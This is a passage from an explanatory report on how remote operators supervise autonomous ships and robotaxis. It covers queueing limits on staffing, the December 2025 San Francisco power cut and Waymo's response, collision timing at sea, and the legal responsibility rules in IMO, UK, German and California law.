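| 15 workers sharing one queue | 10% | 12 seconds |
| 11 workers sharing one queue | 68% | 1 minute |
| 15 workers, each with their own 200 vehicles | 67% | 3 minutes |

The first and third arrangements both have one worker for every 200 vehicles, but the shared queue works far better because any free worker can take the next request. The staffing ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a vehicle will wait. In the second arrangement, each of the 11 workers is busy 91% of the time. This uses their time efficiently, but a vehicle that needs a quick answer may have to wait.

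Now suppose requests rise fivefold to 3,000 an hour. The 15 workers can answer at most 900, so the backlog grows by 2,100 an hour. After ten minutes, 350 requests are waiting, and a vehicle that joins the queue then will wait about 23 minutes. The company would need about 60 workers to bring the share of requests that have to wait back to around one in ten.

Harder questions can have the same effect. If each request took two minutes, the 15 workers could answer only 450 an hour, and the backlog would grow by 150 an hour even without any extra requests.

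The formula works well when vehicles' requests for help are independent, but it fails when one event triggers many requests at once, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Companies have some ways to manage demand. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it plans staffing by city and time of day, and that another centre takes over if one has an outage. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the senator that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Reducing the number of cars reduces new requests, but staff still have to respond to any car already stuck in traffic.

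Answering faster also shortens the queue. In the example, if workers took 45 seconds per request instead of a minute, they could answer 1,200 an hour, the same as adding five workers. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time. Putting too much weight on handling time could encourage rushed answers, and the wrong answer in Austin shows why that would be dangerous.

### The staffing that companies have disclosed

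Published staffing ratios are hard to compare because companies count different workers, vehicles and tasks. Waymo's ratio is the best documented. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any given time and about 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control*. The 70 include the team that responds to collisions and deals with the police.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes Waymo's remote assistance agents as "overseeing" the fleet. There are 43 cars per agent, but the agents don't each watch 43 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* argues that this ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations without help.

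The ratio rules out people secretly driving all the cars. Even if all 70 agents were constantly busy, they could give each car in the fleet an average of only 84 seconds of attention an hour. But those 84 seconds could go to one long request or a dozen short ones, so the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. Waymo treats its own operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential.

Waymo's ratio of cars to workers could be 43, 21 or ten, depending on which cars and workers are counted. Dividing the whole fleet by the 70 agents on duty gives about 43. If only half the cars were on the road at a given moment, each agent would cover about 21 active cars. If employees worked 40 hours a week, Waymo would need about 300 of them to keep 70 agents on duty around the clock, or one for every ten cars.

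The figures also go out of date quickly. Waymo operated in six cities in February and 13 metropolitan areas by September, when Herger (2026) noted in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that the company was not publishing exact fleet sizes. Without a new count of agents, outsiders can't tell whether each agent now covers more cars.

The reported ratio of staff to vehicles depends on which workers are counted. In November 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. *The New York Times* reported the same month that Cruise had 1.5 workers per car, a figure that included its wider operations staff. Cruise's chief executive said that cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. At that rate, the fan-out formula gives 25 to 50 cars per assistant if requests never overlap, so Cruise's staffing left some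 room for busy periods.

Tesla told Markey in March 2026 that its operators monitor a queue of requests and connect to a car only when software assigns them to it. The company did not say how many operators it had. An operator who has to drive a stranded car presumably can't answer other requests until the car has moved.

Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, but have since loosened the rule. Because the rule reflected concerns about taxi drivers losing their jobs as well as about safety, the ratio doesn't show how many vehicles one operator could have handled.

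Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that the South Korean company Woowa Brothers began with one operator for every two or three delivery robots in Seoul. After two years, one operator could supervise more than 20, and human interventions per delivery had fallen to about an eighth of the original number.

If each intervention took as long as before, the fan-out formula would predict an increase from two or three robots per operator to between nine and 17. To supervise more than 20, operators probably also spent less time on each intervention or let some robots wait longer. The 99.2% is a share of distance, so it may understate the operators' work, because a stuck robot can take up an operator's time without moving.

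A robotaxi company can't simply copy this ratio, since a small robot on a pavement can usually wait more safely than a car in a traffic lane. Ship operators have even less evidence to use. The three cargo ships that Massterly supervises still have navigators on the bridge, so they don't show whether one navigator ashore could take charge of three ships with nobody aboard.

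## How do dense traffic and hazards change the operator's task?

Dense traffic and hazards give operators more to work out and less time to do it. They can also affect many vessels or vehicles at once, so requests for help arrive together. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than its remote agents could answer, and some of the cars blocked ambulances and fire crews.

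### Fourteen minutes or three seconds

Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots (22 km/h). Another ship, 4 nautical miles (7.4 km) away to the north-east, is heading west at the same speed. Their paths cross 2.83 nautical miles ahead of each ship, so the closest point of approach is zero. They would collide after:

2.83 / 12 hours ≈ 14 minutes

The westbound ship is on the northbound ship's starboard side, so the northbound ship has to give way. If it turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, it will pass behind the westbound ship at a distance of about one nautical mile. Each minute of delay reduces that distance by about 135 metres. The ships would pass 0.8 nautical miles apart if a supervisor needed three minutes to take over, and 0.3 nautical miles (560 metres) apart if the supervisor needed ten.

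A car at 50 km/h reaches an obstacle 40 metres ahead in 2.9 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road takes about 14 metres, so the car must start braking within 1.9 seconds. If the video and the command each took 250 milliseconds to arrive, a remote driver would have 1.4 seconds to notice the obstacle, understand it and brake. A remote assistant would not be watching. A distant human may therefore prevent the collision between the ships, but only the car's software or someone at the wheel can stop the car from hitting the obstacle.

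Ships can lose this advantage in crowded water. If the other craft were a small boat closing at the same speed, and the sensors detected it only half a nautical mile away, the supervisor would have less than two minutes to respond.

### One turn, two conflicts

The crossing rule specifies what each of two ships must do, but not how to combine duties towards several ships. Suppose a third ship is one nautical mile off the northbound ship's starboard side and slightly behind it, also heading north at 12 knots. The distance between them stays the same, so there is no risk of collision. If the northbound ship now turns 30 degrees to starboard to avoid the westbound ship, it will hit the third ship in just under ten minutes, more than a minute before it would have passed the westbound ship.

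The conflict disappears if the third ship also turns to starboard. It might, because it too will pass within a nautical mile of the westbound ship, but the supervisor can't be sure. Slowing down would also work, although a heavy ship takes minutes to lose speed. The collision-avoidance aid in the Chalmers study assumed that other ships would keep their course and speed, so it could not have predicted the third ship's turn.

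Sometimes the collision-avoidance rules conflict. A ship with one vessel crossing from port and another from starboard should keep its course and speed for the first but give way to the second, and it can't do both. The number of pairs of ships also grows quickly with traffic. Ten ships form 45 pairs, and only nine include the supervisor's own ship, but ships in the other pairs may turn towards it while avoiding each other.

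Small craft are harder to detect than larger ships. Many fishing boats, yachts and kayaks don't carry the transponders that larger ships use to broadcast their positions, and they may return only a weak radar echo in waves. A supervisor ashore depends on the same sensors as the software and so may miss the same boats, whereas an officer on the bridge can also look out of the window.

The rules also require good seamanship and let a ship break them to avoid immediate danger. A programmer can set a minimum passing distance, but good seamanship also means slowing down near a sailing school before any dinghy is on a collision course, or expecting a fishing boat to turn when it reaches the end of its nets. Nobody can list every such case in advance, so the supervisor has to handle the ones the programmer missed, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

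Simulator evidence fits this account. The Trondheim ferry's software could not handle two boats at once, and complex traffic made the navigators in van de Merwe's study slower and less aware. No study in this field has yet measured how well supervisors on shore resolve conflicts among several ships.

Accident reports suggest that overloaded crews fail differently from bored ones. Kaci and Sharma (2026), in *Human Machine Interaction Failure Modes in Maritime Grounding Accidents*, coded 569 decisions from investigations of 30 groundings since 2012 and found two main patterns. In one, a watchkeeper, typically alone, relied on the automation and failed to act. In the other, an overloaded team communicated poorly and acted too late, and junior officers may have hesitated to challenge their seniors.

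Kaci and Sharma link the overloaded pattern to dense traffic, bad weather and technical faults, but they did not record traffic density. All 30 voyages ended in a grounding, so the study can't show how much overload raises the risk of grounding. The difference between overload and boredom still matters for remote operations centres, because an alarm that rouses a bored supervisor may further distract an overloaded one.

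### Why safety operators take over

The best evidence on road traffic comes from a September 2023 survey of 32 safety operators who sit in driverless taxis in Wuhan, China, reported in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025). Heavy traffic and congestion were the main reason for taking over, named by 19 operators (59.4%). About 18% named sudden situations, such as a vehicle emerging from behind an obstruction. Bad weather, intersections and aggressive overtaking were each named by two operators (6.3%).

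The researchers also rode in driverless taxis for two weeks and recorded 85 cases in which the automated driving disengaged. Congestion was again the main cause. They did not report how much of the driving was in congestion, so the figures don't show how much more often operators take over in congestion than on a clear road. Operators may also have taken over in some cases just to move a car that was slow to proceed, when there was no danger.

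Nearly 44% of the operators said they felt bored and tired after an hour of driving. Operators may therefore have to respond quickly to heavy traffic after their attention has faded.

He and colleagues also analysed 290 Californian crash reports and found that crashes were more likely to cause damage at peak hours and when the automation had disengaged. Operators are more likely to take over when a crash is already close, so the second result doesn't prove that takeovers make crashes worse.

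### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. It therefore depended on the agent much more than it does for most requests, which the software resolves before anyone replies.

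In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began recalling some of them because its facilities were losing power. At about 5 p.m., requests to its agents rose far above their usual level. The agents took longer to reply, and some cars sat waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

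Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Together, the stops therefore lasted at least 53 hours. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The company cautioned that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that a car may not always have needed the help it received.

The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark light, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each stop. The minority of cases that needed a human still overwhelmed the agents.

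### What the city recorded

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already on the streets.

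Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times on a day when they were already busy, with 3,978 calls compared with an average of 2,785. They spent more than two and a half hours on the hotline calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes.

SFMTA described three cases that affected the fire department:

- Firefighters at the electrical substation where the power cut began had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get in.
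- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 p.m. and again at 5:55 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A car blocked a street on the way to a building fire. A dispatcher called at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

Stopped Waymo cars also blocked public transport in seven of the 42 incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes many incidents are missing from its records because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. But it concedes it can't easily separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut.

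Waymo's and the city's figures for cars moved by first responders don't fully agree. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo knew of two such cars, while the city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Waymo also knew of 62 cars that its roadside crews or tow trucks had retrieved.

### Who or what was at fault

Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the software in the cars had failed. That description fits the company's slow reaction, since requests surged at about 5 p.m. and the company took nearly an hour to suspend the service.

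But the cars' software also contributed, because it was designed to request confirmation checks. Waymo said it had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet. Agents can easily handle checks that take a few seconds each when only a handful of cars need them, but hundreds of cars may need them at once in a citywide power cut.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed another problem in images from the scene, where some robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to free such cars in a particular order. This could be difficult if remote agents handle each car independently, since an agent could correctly tell one car to proceed without knowing that the car in front is waiting for another agent.

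At a city hearing in March 2026, Bilal Mahmood, an elected city supervisor, asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines in an emergency, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Local knowledge might help an agent, but distance does not explain the backlog, because an extra tenth of a second on the connection adds little to a wait of several minutes in a queue.

### What changed afterwards

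Waymo set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can now also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. These changes address the cause of the surge in requests more directly than hiring more agents would, although the cars cross more dark intersections without an agent's confirmation.

Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rulemaking. The city disagreed and asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, to have companies test those plans in joint exercises and to make data on stopped cars public. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo withheld its figures at a conference with the commission on 9 January. Three weeks later, the company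 disclosed the totals, but not how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

By the March hearing, Waymo had apologised for the disruption. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo and the city agreed that first responders were moving disabled cars too often.

Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, emergency officials can close an area to autonomous vehicles, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes (California Department of Motor Vehicles, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The department can also limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. From 1 July, companies had to answer their emergency lines within 30 seconds (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous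 Vehicle Regulations*, 2026).

Work on these rules began before the power cut. California passed the underlying law in 2024, after earlier complaints from San Francisco, and the DMV published its first draft that August. The 30-second rule addresses the dispatchers' long waits, but a company could meet it by answering the phone promptly and still take an hour to move the car.

The rules also require companies to report when a car becomes immobilised in a traffic lane. The California State Assembly describes the definition as covering only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. About 1,530 of the 1,593 stops in the power cut would therefore not count, although a car that waits ten minutes for an answer can also block an ambulance.

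### Crowds, emergency scenes and floods

Even after preparations for dark traffic lights, Waymo cars were again caught up in gridlock on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie about reports that the manual overrides "did not work as designed". These overrides are meant to let emergency workers move a car themselves, so they matter most when remote help is slow.

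Even a successful override takes up a firefighter's time. According to SFMTA, crews first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker. If the remote worker can't move the car, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away.

The problem extends beyond San Francisco. In July 2026, NHTSA described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, including by driving into active emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. In its letter to developers, the agency rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called an autonomous vehicle that can't interact safely with first responders "a danger to the general public".

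A vehicle may not request help with some hazards. In November 2026, the DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The report does not mention whether any of the cars had requested help. A car that wrongly classifies a lane as open has no reason to request help, so adding remote agents would not prevent that kind of error.

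Floods in San Francisco led Waymo to act earlier. On 18 November 2026, several of its robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets, and the company paused its service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When more storms approached five days later, it stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

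Pausing service before a storm avoids the backlog of help requests because few cars are on the street, but it also leaves people without the service when they may need it. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that restrictions could work as a short-term measure, but that hospital staff and night workers still have to travel. A pause also requires advance warning, so it is possible for a forecast storm but not for an earthquake.

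### When the connection fails too

A hazard can also cut the connection between a craft and its operator. The San Francisco power cut disrupted mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog of requests, so the event is not clear evidence of how losing the connection affects a fleet. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency vehicles after an earthquake, flood or fire.

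Without a connection, a car has to reach a safe stop by itself, and if it gets stuck, only someone on the street can move it. A disconnected ship has to keep avoiding other traffic, as in Porathe's design, because stopping in a busy channel or a strong current may be dangerous.

Designers can badly underestimate how often a ship will need help while its connection is down if they treat the two events as independent. Suppose a ship needs a supervisor's help 1% of the time and its connection is down 0.1% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide for about five minutes a year. But if half of the lost connection time falls in storms when the ship needs help, they coincide for more than four hours a year, 50 times as long.

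### Why hazards overload operators so quickly

In all these cases, hazards can increase the number of requests, the difficulty of each one and the cost of a late answer at the same time. A rough measure of the harm from slow answers is:

harm per hour = requests per hour × average wait × harm per minute of waiting

If each of these doubles, the harm is eight times as great. The wait can grow by much more than that. In the earlier queueing example, a hazard that doubled the requests and made each take 50% longer would give the 15 workers twice the work they could handle.

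The delays can then cause more delays. A car waiting for an answer blocks other cars, which may ask for help too, and the emergency crews it holds up phone the company. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline, according to SFCTA.

The San Francisco records show that requests surged and that delays affected emergency crews, but they do not show whether each request took longer to answer. A dark intersection is probably harder to judge than a row of cones because the agent has to predict whether human drivers will take their turn.

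A remote operations centre could face the same combination when fog in a strait gives every ship there less warning of small boats. A supervisor who can comfortably oversee three ships in clear weather might then have time for only one.

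## Who is legally responsible when the system acts?

At sea, a human master keeps the duty to operate an autonomous ship safely, even from ashore, and the shipowner usually pays for harm caused by a remote operator's mistake. On the road, newer laws move responsibility from the person in the car to the company that makes or runs it. The hardest cases arise when software fails and nobody was careless, because people harmed in a collision at sea usually have to prove fault to recover their losses.

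Responsibility can mean four things in law. An operational duty is the job of running the craft safely. Criminal liability exposes a person or company to punishment by a court, and civil liability obliges them to compensate someone for harm. A regulatory penalty is a fine, a restriction or the loss of a permit. These can fall on different parties after the same accident. For example, if a captain ignores a radar warning and hits another ship, the captain has breached a duty and may face prosecution, while the shipowner pays for the other ship's repairs.

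### One master, possibly ashore

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), the first international safety code for autonomous ships, took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, if the national authority finds that existing rules don't suit the ships' autonomous or remote functions (paragraph 2.1). It therefore excludes passenger ships such as Japan's autonomous ferry.

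The Code is voluntary (paragraph 1.2.4), so its provisions describe what "should" happen. Each ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene (paragraph 8.7.3). The master is responsible for safe operation at all times (paragraph 14.2.1.10) and may be on board or in a remote operations centre (paragraph 14.2.1.11).

If anyone is on board, however, paragraph 14.2.1.12 requires the master to be on board too. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the committee reaffirmed this provision while finalising the text. A company that kept a single technician aboard to look after the engines would therefore need a master aboard too. This gives companies a reason either to remove everyone from the ship or to have the master command it from the bridge.

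Several masters may be responsible for a ship during one voyage (paragraph 14.2.1.13), but only one at any given time (paragraph 14.2.1.14). These paragraphs do not prevent one master from being responsible for several ships at once. For a centre that operates several ships, paragraph 5.9.4 calls for a separate staffing document for each ship and an overall plan for keeping watch, which every national authority involved has to approve.

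Paragraph 14.2.1.15 covers the transfer of command to a centre, within a centre or between centres. Before taking responsibility, the new master should have enough time, resources and procedures to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. If a ship is in a close encounter when a shift ends, the outgoing master should presumably keep command until the new master understands the situation. The paragraph sets no minimum time, so companies and national authorities have to decide how long is enough.

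Under paragraph 14.2.2.1, remote operators may keep watch while the master remains responsible, as officers do on a conventional ship. Under the same paragraph, they should be at least as well qualified as the international convention on seafarers' training requires. The ship must also follow the COLREGs under paragraph 16.2, with no special privileges over other ships.

Companies that develop, deploy or operate the software have a separate duty. Under paragraph 10.5, they should set up ways of ensuring accountability and make their software traceable to them, but the paragraph doesn't require them to pay for accidents.

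In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz distinguishes the master's operational responsibility from legal liability, which the Code does not resolve. He sees a risk that a master will be formally responsible but lack the information, time or means to do the job. The Code's requirements for information, override controls and records are meant to prevent this.

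A ship's flag state, the country whose flag it flies, keeps its duties under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea when the master moves ashore. As Leite Neves da Luz explains, article 94 requires that country to control its ships effectively and ensure that a qualified master is in charge. Article 98 requires it to make masters help people in danger at sea. A master in an office could send a crewless ship to a sinking yacht, but the ship would need equipment to get survivors out of the water without a crew. Chapter 21 of the Code therefore calls for rescue plans and equipment that work without anyone on board.

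### When the rules might become binding

IMO plans to start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, countries are supposed to try the voluntary version and report what they learn.

IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested that the mandatory code enter into force in 2036. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption. It also ran out of time to plan the experience-building phase, in which countries would collect and share their experience.

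The committee is due to take up that plan at its next meeting, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). As of early December 2026, countries therefore have no agreed format for reporting how well having a master ashore works. At the same meeting, the committee is also due to decide what to ask the specialist committees that will review the Code.

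Work on liability is further behind. The IMO's Legal Committee updated its plan for autonomous ships in April 2026 but decided it was too early to set up a working group for its next session, according to the *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) from LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. During the safety committee's debate in May, one country raised the possibility of strict liability for highly autonomous ships, which would require payment for harm without proof of fault. The voluntary Code contains no such rule.

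### Who pays after an accident at sea

International conventions already make shipowners strictly liable for oil pollution, wreck removal and harm to passengers, which means they must pay, up to a limit, without proof of a mistake. The Comité Maritime International (2024), an association that works to make maritime law more uniform, expects these rules to apply to autonomous ships too. But for most other harm to outsiders, such as damage to another ship, the victim usually has to show that someone was negligent.

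Under vicarious liability, a shipowner is generally liable for the negligence of people who work on its behalf, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Comité Maritime International expects this rule to cover a remote operator who navigates a ship negligently, just as it covers an officer on the bridge. The operator's location should make little difference, and letting owners avoid liability by hiring another company to navigate would be a major change to maritime law. This matters to victims because the operator is unlikely to have enough money to compensate them.

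The owner's responsibility is less clear when the connection fails. Suppose a satellite link drops just before a supervisor orders a turn, and the ship hits a trawler. If the supervisor acted correctly and the owner could not have foreseen the failure, neither may have been negligent. The satellite company might be at fault, but the trawler's owner would have to prove that under ordinary national law. The Comité Maritime International therefore thinks an owner's liability may be narrower for remote operators than for a traditional crew.

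Shipowners are usually not liable for mistakes by shipyards, equipment makers and software developers, because these parties are too far removed from the ship's daily operation. A victim could sue them directly, but would have to identify the error and show that it caused the accident. If the developer made the error years earlier, the time limit for a claim may have passed in some countries.

A victim who succeeds might recover more from the software company than from the owner. A convention lets shipowners, and the people whose acts they are responsible for, cap their liability at an amount that depends on the ship's size. Manufacturers have no such right, so a shift in liability towards software companies would expose those companies to potentially unlimited claims, which the industry's existing insurance arrangements were not designed for.

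An owner might also be at fault for choosing an unreliable system, testing it badly or failing to train its staff. But the Comité Maritime International warns that many legal systems would not expect an owner to find a hidden defect in complex software. The owner, operator and developer might then all show that they took reasonable care, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

### How collision law divides the loss

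Most collision claims rely on the 1910 Collision Convention or national laws based on it. The convention assigns fault to vessels. Under the text reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, a vessel solely at fault pays for the damage. If two vessels are at fault, each is liable in proportion to its share of the fault. If the collision was accidental or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss.

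Ireland's version of these rules, in the *Maritime Conventions Act, 1911* (Irish Statute Book, 1911), also splits liability equally when both ships are at fault but a court can't tell which was more at fault. To see how much the court's finding on fault matters, suppose an autonomous ship suffers $2 million of damage in a collision and a conventional ship suffers $10 million. The table ignores any cap on liability.

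| Court's finding | Autonomous ship's owner bears | Conventional ship's owner bears |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous ship alone at fault | $12 million | Nothing |
| Autonomous ship 60% at fault, the other 40% | $7.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Both at fault, shares impossible to establish | $6 million | $6 million |
| Accident, or cause in doubt | $2 million | $10 million |

If investigators can't work out why the software turned the autonomous ship, the conventional ship's owner could bear $10 million of the $12 million loss despite doing nothing wrong. A good record of the software's decisions could therefore save that owner millions of dollars.

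According to Teare in *Apportionment of Liability for Damage Caused by Two or More Vessels*, an English court divides liability by considering how much each ship's fault contributed to the damage and how blameworthy it was. A court can assess contribution for software as well as for people, but blameworthiness is harder to assess because the court may have to compare an officer who was not keeping a lookout with a program that misclassified a fishing boat.

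Lawyers disagree about whether the convention can deal with faulty software. *Collision liability and autonomous ships*, from the International Union of Marine Insurance, argues that the convention does not provide for a collision caused by a contractor's faulty work on a ship. *Remote Control and Autonomous Shipping*, a study from Swansea University, concludes that new legislation is needed to clarify collision and product liability.

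The Comité Maritime International's *Report of the CMI IWG Sub-Group on MASS and Collisions* (2025) is more optimistic. The group of maritime lawyers points out that the convention refers to the fault "of the vessel" and never mentions a human. If courts accept that a defective product can be at fault, they could treat a software error as the ship's fault without finding that a person was careless. Some legal systems, including those based on French law, already accept that objects can be at fault. In others, judges would have to change how they usually interpret the convention.

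The group also thought that an unidentified programming error could lead to an equal split. That would make sense if the other ship was at fault too. But one passage in the group's report suggests an equal split even if neither ship was at fault. This is hard to reconcile with article 2 of the convention, which seems to leave each side with its own loss in that case.

Article 6 of the convention bars legal presumptions of fault, so countries that follow it can't presume that the autonomous ship is to blame. A judge may still infer fault from what happened. If a ship suddenly turns towards a well-lit vessel on a clear night, the judge can conclude that something was wrong with its system. This could help victims who can't examine the software, but it helps less when a system error leads to a plausible manoeuvre.

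A court would also need a standard for judging the ship's behaviour. The group suggested asking what a "reasonable MASS" would do, and thought the IMO's Code may provide guidance. An owner who ignores the Code could then have more trouble in court, even though it is voluntary. Most of the group thought autonomous ships should not face a much higher standard than crewed ones, partly to avoid punishing owners who invest in safer technology. Others argued that an owner who chooses to remove the crew takes a risk and should be held responsible for it.

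These questions could reach the courts before fully autonomous ships are common. The group gives the example of a ship allowed to run on autopilot without a lookout as long as its radar shows nothing within 5 nautical miles (9.3 km). If the ship hit a wooden boat that the radar had missed, a court would have to decide whether relying on the radar was a fault.

### Britain: companies take the driver's place

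The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives itself. This company will often be the manufacturer or software developer. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* explains that the company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and must ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the legal test for self-driving.

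The Act distinguishes between vehicles with and without a "user-in-charge", someone inside who is in a position to take control. While the vehicle drives itself, that person is immune from offences arising from how it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They keep other duties, including insuring the vehicle, and must take over if it issues a "transition demand". If they don't respond in the time allowed, they lose their immunity for what happens afterwards.

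A vehicle without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys, and using such a vehicle without one is an offence. Under the Act, the operator is a company, which may employ many remote workers. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the operator will have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems, and the authorities can fine it for breaching its licence.

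Victims have a simpler route to compensation under an older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to work out whether a sensor, a line of code or a remote worker caused the accident. No comparable rule exists for ship collisions.

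Most of the new system is not yet in operation. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The government aims to implement the Act in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*). The safety principles that will guide authorisation were still in draft as of September 2026 (ITS UK, *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, 2026). Someone who lets a driver assistance system steer in Britain today is therefore still legally the driver.

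### Germany: a legal role for the remote worker

German law describes the remote worker's job in more detail. An amendment to the Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas if a person provides "technical supervision". That person must be able to approve manoeuvres and switch off the automated driving, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly.

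When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it has to stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the data the supervisor needs to assess it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if that data is good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre won't endanger traffic. If a supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would put people at risk, the vehicle must not carry it out and has to stop safely. The law therefore requires the supervisor and the vehicle to check each other's manoeuvres, similar to what Waymo describes for its own cars.

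The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must maintain the vehicle and make sure someone carries out the technical supervision. The keeper is also strictly liable for injuries and damage, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident involving automated driving. A supervisor is personally liable only if at fault, and the keeper's compulsory insurance must cover them. These rules protect the supervisor from most of the financial risk, but not from prosecution for negligently injuring someone.

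Since December 2025, a German regulation has allowed remote driving for a five-year trial period and treats the person steering from a distance as the driver. When something goes wrong, that person has different legal duties from a worker who approves a vehicle's path, even if the two sit in the same room.

### California: a notice instead of a ticket

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car after it made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. From 1 July 2026, California law allows an officer to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours.

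The notice carries no fine, unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, so its effect depends on how the DMV responds. The department can restrict a company's fleet, as it did when it banned Waymo from freeways, and a restriction could cost the company far more than a few hundred dollars per offence. But a single illegal turn is unlikely to lead to a restriction, so a company may face no direct penalty for minor offences unless they form a pattern.

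California also requires companies to train their remote workers, and anyone who drives a vehicle remotely needs a licence for that type of vehicle. Each driverless car must have a voice link that lets emergency responders speak to a remote worker. These duties fall on the company, so a slow or badly trained remote worker primarily puts the company's permit at risk.

California has no equivalent of Britain's rule that the insurer pays first, so an injured person has to seek compensation through ordinary claims for negligence or a defective product. The state requires companies to have at least $5 million in insurance or other financial security, which makes it more likely that a successful claim will be paid.

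### The EU's product liability rules for software

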